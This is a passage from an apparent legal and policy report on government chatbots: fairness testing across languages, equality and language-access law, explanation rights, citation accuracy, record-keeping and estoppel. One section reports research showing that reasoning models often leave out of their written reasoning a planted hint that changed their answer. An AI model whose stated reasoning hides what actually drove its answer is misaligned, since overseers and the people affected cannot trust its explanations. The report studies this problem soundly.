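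Of the 12 answers to a question directly about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about postal voting produced 36 answers. Nine of these mentioned the number, and only four of the nine explained the signature check. The other five could lead a voter who leaves the number off to think her vote will not count. So people who already knew about the rule got better answers about it than people who didn't.

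To test for this, a team can write each question in several versions. One might use the benefit's official name and another "my heating money". Others might contain spelling mistakes, use a regional dialect, or mention the user's religion where it is legally irrelevant. The chatbot's answer to every version should include the points that the answer key requires. The team should also change a fact that does matter, such as the user's savings, and check that the answer changes, because a chatbot that told everyone the same thing would otherwise pass.

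Generative chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so the team also needs to measure how often the legal outcome changes when the wording doesn't. If it changes in 4% of identical repeats and 12% of reworded ones, most of the inconsistency in the reworded questions comes from the wording.

If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, testers should also check whether a user's history changes its answers. *AI and Elections*, a report by the American nonprofit States United, compared ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voting questions and reports incomplete and inconsistent answers from both. According to CyberScoop, the testers used Google's AI both in private browsing mode and from accounts that had visited election-sceptical websites. A public body could use a similar design, asking the same question about a benefit from a new account and from one that has previously discussed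 immigration.

### The UK duty to look for discrimination

The UK's Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, where a practice applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Race is a protected characteristic that includes nationality and ethnic origin, so a chatbot that gives worse answers in Urdu could indirectly discriminate by race, even though language itself is not a protected characteristic.

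Under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Act, a public body must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The main authority on how this applies to software is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges argued that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

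Nobody proved that the police force's software was biased. The lower court had rejected the claim partly for that reason, but the Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse", because the purpose of the equality duty is to make a public body find out. The force had to take reasonable steps to do so before and during its use of the software, and could not delegate this. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data on commercial grounds, which the judges found understandable, but they held that this did not excuse the police. They also held that the force was not excused because officers checked each match or because it was only running a trial.

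The police had offered statistics from an officer who reviewed 290 alerts and saw no sign of bias, but he knew nothing about the people who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert, because the system deleted their data. A chatbot team makes a similar mistake if it looks for unequal treatment only in complaints and user surveys, because a person who got a wrong answer in Urdu and believed it is unlikely to appear in either.

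In *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (2020), Maxwell and Tomlinson treat the case as a question of whether the public body or the person affected should have to test for discrimination and prove it. With chatbots, there are strong reasons to put the burden on the public body. A user sees only her own answer and can't compare it with others, while the team running the chatbot can ask it the same question in two languages in a few seconds.

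The duty applied in *Bridges* depends on the context, so a court might expect less of a benefits chatbot than of a system that can lead to a police stop. The duty also governs only the process, so a department that tested its chatbot, found a gap and considered it seriously could launch anyway without breaching section 149. Users might still sue it for indirect discrimination.

### Language rights in the United States

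American law on language has changed a great deal since March 2025. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers state and local bodies that receive federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court relied on regulations under Title VI to hold that a school district had discriminated against Chinese-speaking children by teaching them only in English. Under later federal guidance, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025), recipients had to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access. How much they had to do depended on how many such people there were, how often they used the service, how important the service was and what the help would cost.

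In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court stopped private citizens from suing under Title VI over practices that merely have unequal effects. That left federal departments to enforce the rules against such practices, and important ones have now abandoned this enforcement. The Department of Justice (2025) removed liability for unequal effects from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, so they now forbid only intentional discrimination. The health department, HHS (2026), announced a similar rule on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security, DHS (2026), withdrew its guidance on language access for the bodies it funds on 14 July 2026.

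A state health agency whose chatbot answers badly in Spanish faces little risk of federal enforcement under Title VI unless someone can prove that the agency intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that knowing about an unequal effect does not by itself prove an intention to cause it, so an agency should not avoid testing for fear of what it might find.

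In *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argued that the president's 2025 order on English did not change the duties of state and local bodies. New Title VI rules have since removed much of the basis for enforcing those duties, but narrower laws remain. The Food and Nutrition Act, for example, requires states to use bilingual staff and printed material for food assistance in areas where many low-income households speak a language other than English. Some states and cities also have their own language laws.

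Title VI does not cover federal agencies' own services. An order by President Clinton had held agencies to the same standard since 2000, but President Trump revoked it on 1 March 2025 in an order that made English the official language (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may still offer other languages. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice recommends using technology for the translations agencies need, although the government's own guide advises agencies to keep a human translator involved.

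Auditors can still object to unequal service where the law no longer clearly forbids it. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s scripted chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. English speakers could choose from prepared options or type a question into a search box, but Spanish speakers had only the options. TIGTA wanted the versions to match for the sake of "fair and equitable treatment", and the IRS has asked its supplier to add the search box. Its absence probably disadvantaged Spanish speakers less than it seems, since the English box failed on 44 of the 53 terms the auditors tried. Unless the search improves, adding it in Spanish would make the two versions equal without fixing these failures.

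### Official languages

The law gives speakers of an official language a right to service in that language, so they do not have to prove discrimination. Finland's Language Act entitles people to use Finnish or Swedish with state authorities and with bilingual local authorities. Authorities must uphold this right without waiting to be asked, and must inform the public in both languages.

Sjölund (2026), in *Hur beaktar myndigheter de språkliga rättigheterna i den digitala miljön?*, checked how well Finnish authorities respect language rights online. He wrote the review as an intern at Folktinget, an assembly that promotes the rights of Finland's Swedish speakers, which does not necessarily endorse his conclusions. Five of the bilingual regional health and welfare bodies had a chatbot, and all but Kymenlaakso's worked in Swedish. Helsinki's chatbot for housing applications also worked only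 in Finnish, while the national tax, benefits and customs authorities had Swedish chatbots that worked well. The review mainly shows whether a Swedish version existed, since Sjölund did not score the answers.

He also cites a 2024 government survey in which 40% of Finnish speakers had used a chatbot, compared with 27% of Swedish speakers in areas where they are the majority and 23% where they are a minority. Missing or poor Swedish versions may explain some of this difference.

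The Language Act does not explicitly require digital services to be equally good in Finnish and Swedish, and Sjölund argues that the law on digital services should require this. The bill on generative advice requires authorities to assess discriminatory effects, but he points out that it does not expressly require Swedish advice to match the Finnish. The quality of the source material is a particular concern because practically every ministry's website had material in Finnish that was missing or late in Swedish. A chatbot that searched only the Swedish pages would have the same gaps.

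GOV.UK Chat has a similar limitation in Wales. Its index leaves out non-English pages, so it cannot base an answer on the official Welsh text. The Welsh Language Act 1993 calls for equal treatment of Welsh and English in public business, as far as is reasonably practicable.

### The Spanish gap in election answers

De la Fuente and colleagues measured how much worse chatbots' answers can get in Spanish than in English. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots 15 factual questions about voting in each of ten states, which produced 900 answers in each language. Seven analysts marked the answers against a key compiled mainly from official sources.

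| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

The gap between the English and Spanish answers was 16 percentage points, and omissions accounted for almost two-thirds of it. Spanish speakers more often got the correct main point without the deadline, exception or alternative they needed to act on it. On the basic question of whether a person could vote by post, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 percentage points lower than the English figure. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so a team cannot detect omissions by checking length.

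Translation caused some of the problems. For instance, literal translations confused polling places with county election offices. The chatbots may also have searched the web less often in Spanish. When asked a separate set of leading questions about disputed claims, they gave no linked sources in one in six Spanish answers, compared with about 3% of English answers. Factual answers without sources were much less likely to be complete.

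A government chatbot that always searches official pages should avoid that last problem, so the 16-point gap is not an estimate for America.gov or AskCA. But such a chatbot's gap could be wider if few of those pages exist in Spanish. The study covered states with complicated or recently changed rules, and the testers asked each question only once, so De la Fuente and colleagues treat differences between individual chatbots as only indicative.

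### A paired test

A team can measure the gap in its own chatbot by asking it the same questions in both languages and having bilingual experts mark every answer against a single answer key. The table shows invented results for 200 questions.

| | Right in the other language | Wrong in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **Wrong in English** | 4 | 16 | 20 |
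| **Total** | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Accuracy is 180/200, or 90%, in English and 164/200, or 82%, in the other language. The 160 questions that the chatbot got right in both languages and the 16 it got wrong in both do not help to show which language works better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 24 questions with different results:

```
McNemar's statistic = (20 − 4)² / (20 + 4)
                    = 256 / 24
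                    ≈ 10.7
```

If the chatbot were equally accurate in both languages, each of those 24 questions would be as likely to favour one language as the other. Chance would then produce a statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one of 10.7 or higher about once in 1,000 tests. The team can therefore be confident that the gap is real. It is likely between 3 and 13 percentage points (95% interval).

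Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the questions are equally hard in both languages. If the team had used a different set of 200 questions for each language and found the same 90% and 82%, the corresponding statistic would be only 5.3, which chance would produce about once in 50 tests. Random variation in a generative chatbot's answers does little to bias a paired test, since it tends to favor one language on some questions and the other language on others.

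The number of questions also affects the result. With 50 questions and the same proportions, the chatbot would answer five correctly only in English and one correctly only in the other language. The statistic would be 2.7, below the threshold, and a careless team might report that it had found no inequality. The team should publish the confidence interval with the test result, so that readers can see how large a gap the test could have missed.

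The published results for GPT-5.5, the most accurate chatbot in the election study, show why pairing is useful. It answered about 134 of 150 questions accurately and completely in English and 123 in Spanish. Based on those totals alone, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Counting the questions it got right in only one language might show whether it was.

McNemar's test cannot identify the cause of a gap, so someone has to read the 20 answers that were right only in English. If most of them depend on untranslated pages, the department needs to translate those pages. If the chatbot found the right page but confused two benefits with similar names, a list of approved translations may be enough. The team should also weigh the errors by the harm they could cause, because the four questions that failed only in English could include one where the wrong answer makes someone miss an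 appeal deadline.

The same method works for dialect, spelling and stated identity. The team simply replaces the second language with a reworded version of each question.

### Making answers easier to read

Many people find government English hard to read, so they get less information from the same text than other readers do. A chatbot can help by using shorter sentences, explaining terms and putting the next step first, but it should not change the rule.

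Someone on Pension Credit can usually keep it for up to 4 weeks abroad, or up to 26 weeks if they go for medical treatment. A chatbot could put this simply: "You can go abroad for up to 4 weeks and still get Pension Credit. If you go for medical treatment, you can stay for up to 26 weeks." The answer "Your Pension Credit stops after 4 weeks abroad" is even easier to read, but it leaves out the longer limit for medical treatment, so a woman who needed an operation might cancel it or come home too early.

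Markers should therefore score simplified answers against the same key as ordinary ones. They should check especially for missing exceptions and for "may" changed to "must" or the reverse, because these small words often determine the legal meaning.

Letting the chatbot guess how well someone reads is risky. Poor spelling may come from dyslexia, a second language or a cheap phone. If the chatbot left out exceptions when a message was badly spelled, it would give worse answers to disabled people and ethnic minorities, even though nobody intended it. Offering everyone a button for a simpler version avoids the need to guess.

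Equal treatment sometimes requires different content. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), a case about economic development services for French speakers, the Supreme Court of Canada held that identical services may not produce real equality if two language communities have different needs. For a chatbot, this mostly means adding information. A deaf user who asks how to challenge a decision needs the helpline number and also a contact method she can use. Her rights and deadlines stay the same unless the law gives her an extension.

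### People who cannot use the chatbot

Disability law covers barriers that nobody intended. The Equality Act requires British public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and those that provide services must plan these adjustments in advance. In the United States, section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible, and section 504 forbids disability discrimination in programmes that those agencies run or fund. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted an international standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, for state and local government websites and apps. The changes to Title VI did not repeal any of these statutes.

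Chatbots create some barriers that ordinary web pages do not. If an answer appears word by word, a screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, may miss it or keep interrupting itself. A session that expires after a few minutes can shut out someone who types slowly, and a voice chatbot may not understand a person with a speech impairment. Software can detect some of these faults, but testers also need to watch disabled people try to complete real tasks and compare their success rate with that of other users.

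Some people will never use the chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, for example, is in a smartphone app, so a pensioner without a smartphone cannot use it. Lack of internet access is not a protected characteristic in Britain, but age and disability are, and a service available only through an app could disadvantage older and disabled people. Sjölund reports that the Finnish Language Board has warned that digital services can exclude people even in their own language, because some lack the reading and writing skills needed to use them. The board wants people to be able to deal with authorities orally and in person, and the Finnish bill treats automated advice as an addition to telephone and in-person service.

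The chatbot's logs contain nothing about people who never open it, so a public body can learn more about them from its claims data. If claims from people over 80 fall after it launches a chatbot and shortens its helpline hours, while claims from younger pensioners hold steady, it should suspect that the changes have prevented some people over 80 from claiming.

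## Explaining answers and keeping a record

"Explanation" can mean several things that the law treats differently. A pensioner who asks a chatbot about Pension Credit may want to know the legal basis of the answer, such as the regulation on how savings count. If she claims and the benefits office refuses, she will want its reasons, which connect the rule to the facts the office found about her. She may also want an account of the system, meaning what data the software uses, what instructions it follows and which model writes the text.

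None of these explanations can replace another. If the office tells a claimant that a language model helped to assess her claim, she still doesn't know whether the assessment included her late husband's savings. If the office sends her the regulation, she still has to guess which requirement she didn't meet.

A public body should give the legal basis to anyone who asks, because the law is public, but few statutes require this. It owes reasons mainly to people it has made a decision about. The strongest rights to an explanation of the system also depend on a decision, though freedom-of-information law and voluntary publication give everyone some access.

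### The duty to give reasons

English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts often find that fairness requires them. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners his reasons for the minimum terms he set, partly because they could not otherwise tell whether he had made a mistake they could challenge. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), the House held that reasons can be brief but must let the reader understand how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute.

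Statutes fill many of the gaps. If a Pension Credit decision letter contains no reasons, the claimant has a month to ask for them in writing, and the department should reply within 14 days where practicable. The US rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, are stricter. A state that refuses or cuts someone's cover must send a notice giving its specific reasons and the regulations that support them.

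All of these duties start with a decision, so a chatbot's guidance does not trigger them.

### European rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed a very good credit rating, even though its check had rated her a poor risk.

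The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision, so a company cannot satisfy it with a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. A benefits office could easily do this, for example by telling a woman on Pension Credit that she would have received £10 a week more if her savings had been £12,000 instead of £17,000.

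The right covers decisions that fall under Article 22. After *SCHUFA*, these can include a chatbot's assessment that officials nearly always follow, but not its ordinary guidance. British law has kept a similar right of access, although EU court rulings made since 2021 do not bind British judges.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions in which a human also takes part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere.

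Article 86 of the AI Act will probably be of little use to claimants before 2 December 2027. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the European Union did not postpone Article 86 in the amendments it published that July. But it did postpone the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk until December 2027. Until those rules apply, a public body can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

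Even afterwards, Article 86 will not cover someone who gives up after reading a chatbot's answer. The European Commission's list of examples, *Essential Services*, classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits and those answers influence the decision. The applicant could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86. If she instead asked a public chatbot the same question, got a wrong answer and never applied, she could not ask for an explanation, because there would be no decision to explain.

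### France's rules on algorithms

French law reaches further than the GDPR in two ways. The government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 10* that Article L.311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration covers individual decisions based on an algorithm even if a person makes the final choice. The article also applies whether or not the algorithm uses personal data, according to Vie publique, the French government's public information service.

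The decision must carry a notice that an algorithm was involved. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without this notice has been void. On request, the authority must also supply four things, which Etalab (2020), the government's open data team, lists in its training material:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it used and where they came from
- its parameters and their weights, as applied to the person's situation
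- the operations it carried out

Another French statute requires the authority to understand its software well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the software treated the person. The Constitutional Council added in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A language model does not normally change while it is in use, but its operators would still struggle to say how much weight it gave to someone's savings.

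The French rights work poorly in practice. In 2023, researchers at a university near Paris sent test requests about 14 algorithms used by public and private bodies. Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, report six replies on the substance, of which only one was positive. It came from the public employment service, which released the source code of a program for prioritising jobseekers' emails. A month's silence from an authority also counts as a refusal under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017).

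Ducros and colleagues explain that Article L.300-2 of the same French code treats a public body's source code as an administrative document that people can request, subject to exceptions such as protected secrets. This right does not depend on a decision. The standing instructions that developers give a chatbot should arguably count as administrative documents too.

### What someone who only asked a question can demand

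| Rule | When it applies | What the person can get | After guidance from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Pension Credit rules | A decision she can appeal | Written reasons | Nothing |
| US Medicaid notice rules | A refusal or cut in cover | Reasons and the regulations behind them | Nothing |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An automated decision under Article 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Nothing, unless the output works as a decision |
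| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing |
| France, Article L.311-3-1 | An individual decision based on an algorithm | A notice and, on request, the four items above | Nothing |
| France, Article L.300-2 | Any request | Source code, with exceptions | Source code, with exceptions |

DSIT wrote in the appeals section of its official record of GOV.UK Chat, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." This is probably right in law, but it means that a pensioner whom the chatbot wrongly discourages from claiming a benefit has no right to be told why it gave that answer. In France she might be able to get the source code, but that would not help her.

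A public body can voluntarily close most of this gap by stating in the answer which rule it applied and to which facts. It can do this without disclosing anything about the model.

### Why a link is not a reason

Under each answer, GOV.UK Chat lists the official pages it used. In the chatbot's terms and conditions, DSIT makes users responsible for checking that answers are accurate. To check a six-sentence answer with three links, a user has to work out which page supports which sentence, find the right paragraph and decide whether it applies to her, and people who need the chatbot are unlikely to find this easy.

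The page a chatbot cites may not support its answer. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers.

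These assistants searched the open web or answered from their training data, and newer models have since replaced them. A chatbot limited to official pages should do better. The Government Digital Service tests whether GOV.UK Chat's answers follow the retrieved text, but its account of that work gives no figure for how often a linked page supports the sentence that cites it. An answer can follow the retrieved text and still have a wrong citation, for example if the model takes a deadline from one page and cites another.

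Small error rates also add up over an answer. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, and the errors are independent, a six-sentence answer will be fully supported only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A team should therefore publish the percentage of whole answers that are fully supported, as well as the percentage of sentences. To measure this, a marker compares each sentence with only the cited passage, not the rest of the website.

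A chatbot may also cite a page that supports a sentence but played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. The model writes something it learned from its training text, then attaches a document that agrees. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. This is harmless until the law changes, when the model may repeat last year's figure from memory and link to this year's page. Developers can test for the problem by changing a figure in the retrieved passage and asking the same question again. If the answer keeps the old figure, the model is not relying on the page.

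### Whether the model's stated reasoning is the real one

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Government Digital Service has used instructions that encourage this in GOV.UK Chat. That text can leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint at one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

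Both models are now old, and a planted hint is an artificial test, but something similar could happen with a benefits question. If a foreign-sounding name made a chatbot more likely to answer "you do not qualify", its reasoning might mention only the person's savings.

For ordinary guidance, I would not make too much of this.

 

A pensioner needs a justification that she can check against the law without knowing what happened inside the model. Human officials do not always know their own motives either, and courts generally judge the reasons the officials gave. Hidden influences on a chatbot's answers matter much more for equal treatment, and tests with reworded questions can expose them.

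They also matter when software decides a claim. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, so an office that let a language model decide could not safely send out the explanation the model generates, which may not match how it reached the decision. If a rules engine calculates the award, the office can give the claimant the conditions the program checked and the figures it used to reach the result.

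### A benefits answer with its reasons

Suppose a 72-year-old woman who lives alone tells a chatbot that she has £17,000 in savings and asks about Pension Credit. The chatbot replies, "You are unlikely to qualify because your savings are too high," and links to the official Pension Credit guide. The answer is wrong because the chatbot applied the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit, whereas Pension Credit has no upper limit. She could find this in the guide, but the chatbot hasn't told her what to look for.

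A better answer has four parts:

| Part | Text of the answer |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Your savings do not stop you getting Pension Credit, but they count as £14 a week of income. |
| Rule | The first £10,000 of savings is ignored. Every £500 above that, or part of £500, counts as £1 a week. |
| Fact applied | You said you have £17,000, which is £7,000 over £10,000. £7,000 ÷ £500 = 14. |
| Source | State Pension Credit Regulations 2002, regulation 15(6), and the section on savings in the official guide. |

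The chatbot should then ask about her weekly income, any disability benefits and whether she cares for someone, because it cannot yet tell whether she would receive a payment.

Each part exposes a different mistake. If the chatbot had misread £17,000 as £170,000, she would see the wrong figure at once. If it had used the Universal Credit limit, an adviser would recognise the error from the rule without repeating the conversation. The format also makes automatic checking easier, because software can compare the stated rule with the cited passage and the stated fact with what the user typed.

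### What the record should contain

A public body needs a record of each conversation to investigate complaints, find other people who got the same wrong answer and, in a dispute, establish what the chatbot told someone. Running the question again cannot replace this record, because the chatbot may word its answer differently, the official page may have changed, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

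| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's exact words and the earlier messages the system used | Shows whether she gave the deciding fact |
| Answer | The full text as displayed, including any refusal | Shows whether a condition was there, and where |
| Time | Date, time and time zone | Fixes which law and which deadline applied |
| Sources | The passages the model received, the links shown and the version of each page | Separates a faulty page from a faulty answer |
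| Software | The exact model version, and the versions of the instructions, search and safety checks | Lets staff find other answers from the same setup |
| Notices | The wording and position of any warning, and any offer of human help | Shows what the user could have known |

The sources are the easiest part of the record to lose, because GOV.UK Chat's index replaces the old text whenever a department changes a page. A link saved in March may lead to different words in May, so the record needs a copy of each passage or a reference to an archived version.

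A product name alone does not identify a model precisely enough. DSIT published the full identifier of the model used in its 2025 pilot, which includes a release date as well as the name Claude Sonnet 4. DSIT stores questions, answers and the details of each model response for 12 months. GOV.UK Chat uses a model to classify the question as well as to write the answer, so those details could show whether an error began during classification.

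### The user's copy and how long to keep records

Users should have their own copy of the conversation. ACUS recommends a written record with the date and time. It also wants the record to include a notice if the agency considers itself free to depart from what the chatbot said. Screenshots often cut off the question or the warning, so a button that saves the whole conversation, with its sources and a reference number, is much more useful.

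Under data protection law, European and British users can also ask a public body for a copy of any conversation it can link to them, and the body normally has a month to reply. GOV.UK Chat groups conversations using a code from the user's government login. DSIT said in its privacy notice for the pilot that clearing the history from a phone did not remove it from the servers, where it stayed for 12 months.

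Croydon Council, in London, anonymises its AI assistant's transcripts, so it cannot tell who said what, and removes them after 28 days. This protects residents' privacy, but the council may be unable to find a conversation that someone complains about, even in the first week.

Twelve months can also be too short. If a pensioner asked a chatbot in November 2025 whether to include her winter fuel payment in her tax return, a record kept for 12 months would be gone by the end of November 2026. Her online return for 2025–26 is not due until 31 January 2027, and she has four years from the end of the tax year to reclaim any tax she overpaid.

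The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and a chatbot's logs can contain details of illness, debt and immigration status. Users of GOV.UK Chat agree not to enter personal data, and filters catch some of what they enter anyway. But people asking about benefits often have to give someone's age, income or disability to get a useful answer. A public body can reduce the risk by unlinking the logs from the user's account early, restricting who can read them, and deleting the user's own words sooner than the answer, sources and software versions. The GDPR allows the public body to refuse a request to erase a record it needs for a legal claim.

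The body could also add a digital signature to the user's copy. This is a code that it creates with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the text. The body could then delete the conversation on schedule and still confirm years later that a saved copy was genuine. Signatures would not help people who saved nothing, so they should supplement a reasonable retention period.

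### When conversations are public records

Freedom-of-information laws let people request records that public bodies hold, which can include other people's conversations with a chatbot. Montana CSI's *Terms of Service* cover a chatbot run by the state's insurance and securities regulator. Users accept that the chatbot records their conversations for training and quality checks, and that these conversations "may be considered public records under Montana law". The regulator also tells users not to enter information that identifies them.

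That warning should appear beside the box where people type, because someone with an insurance problem may well describe a diagnosis before reading any terms. Montana may still withhold some conversations, since its constitution gives the public a right to examine official documents except where individual privacy clearly outweighs the merits of disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has an exemption for personal data. But deleting names may not be enough to protect someone's privacy. A question from an 84-year-old widow about three disabled grandchildren could identify her in a small town.

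Disclosure can also expose errors that the public body has missed. With a month of answers about one welfare benefit, stripped of personal details, a journalist or advice charity could check them against the law. A body that deletes transcripts after 28 days will have little to release, but it must not delete them to avoid disclosing them under a request it has already received. In Britain, destroying a record to prevent its disclosure to someone entitled to it is a criminal offence. Requests can also cover the chatbot's instructions and test results, which contain far less personal data and give outsiders a better picture of the system than a handful of conversations would.

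## When a public body is bound by its chatbot's answers

Suppose a woman receives a disability benefit of 700 a month in her country's currency. The statute lets her earn up to 800 a month and stops the benefit for any month in which she earns more. Her employer offers her extra shifts, so she asks the benefits agency's chatbot how much she can earn. It answers, "You can earn up to 1,000 a month and keep your full benefit." A permanent notice under the text box warns that AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

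She takes the shifts, and her pay rises from 780 to 980 a month. Six months later the agency discovers her earnings and demands that she repay six months of benefit, a total of 4,200. The shifts brought in only 1,200, so following the official answer has cost her 3,000.

She has a strong moral case, since she asked the body that runs the benefit and did what it told her. But the legislature set the limit at 800, and the agency has no power to raise it. If a wrong answer could raise it for her, whoever maintains the chatbot could change the statute by mistake. She would also keep her benefit while another claimant who earned 980 without asking lost his. Every legal system must decide how much of this loss falls on the person who trusted the answer.

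### Estoppel in the United States

Estoppel is a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. Courts routinely apply it between private parties, but American federal courts hardly ever apply it against the government.

The leading modern case is about crop insurance. In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to a federal corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the corporation's local agent, a committee, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had been winter wheat land. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application. Drought destroyed most of the wheat in July. The corporation then refused to pay for the reseeded acres because a regulation printed in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, excluded them.

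In *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the corporation, even though it accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. Justice Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent does not know it. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the Federal Register, because a farmer who did would never have time to plant any crops. His objection is even stronger for a chatbot, which an agency offers because most people cannot work through the regulations themselves.

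The Idaho committee wrongly said yes, but an official can also wrongly say no, as one did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981). In a meeting of about 15 minutes in June 1974, Hansen asked a Social Security field representative whether she could get a benefit for mothers whose husbands had died. He told her she was not eligible, and she left without applying. The agency's manual instructed staff to recommend a written application to anyone who was unsure, but he had not done so. Eleven months later she learned that she was eligible, applied, and received arrears for the previous 12 months, the most the statute allowed. The Court refused her benefits for the earlier period because the statute required an application, the manual had no legal force, and, in the majority's view, the official had not caused her to do or omit anything that she "could not correct at any time".

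Justice Marshall replied that people who know nothing of Social Security law inevitably give great weight to what an official tells them. He was surely right. Hansen could have applied the next day but had no reason to, and someone whom a chatbot wrongly turns away is in the same position.

Charles Richmond's case is almost the same as that of the woman with the extra shifts. He received a disability annuity because his eyesight had become too poor for his job as a Navy welder. Before 1982, he would have lost the annuity if he earned 80% or more of the job's current pay for two years in a row, but Congress then reduced this to a single year. In 1986 Richmond was driving a school bus and had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old rule and gave him an outdated official form that also stated it. Richmond earned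 $19,936 that year and lost six months of his annuity, worth $3,993.

A chatbot that retrieves an outdated page nobody has withdrawn makes the same mistake as the specialist who used an old form in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority relied on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which allows money to leave the Treasury only if a law has appropriated it. Congress had appropriated money for annuities that met the statutory conditions, and Richmond's did not, so no court could order the payment. The majority reasoned that if courts could order such payments, officials who disliked a new restriction on benefits could cancel it by advising people that it did not apply. The justices also expected agencies to respond to liability by giving less advice, which would hurt poorer people most.

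Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a "red herring". He wrote that Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, so a payment based on a misreading of the rules still comes from appropriated money. Marshall dissented again, pointing out that lower courts had been accepting some estoppel claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public funds.

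### What *Richmond* left open

The government wanted the Court to rule that estoppel never applies to it. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a brief that estoppel would give officials' misstatements the force of law. The Court declined to adopt that rule and decided only that nobody can use estoppel to obtain public money that a statute denies them. OPM, the personnel office that had refused Richmond, has since relied on the ruling to reject other claims, including one about annual leave.

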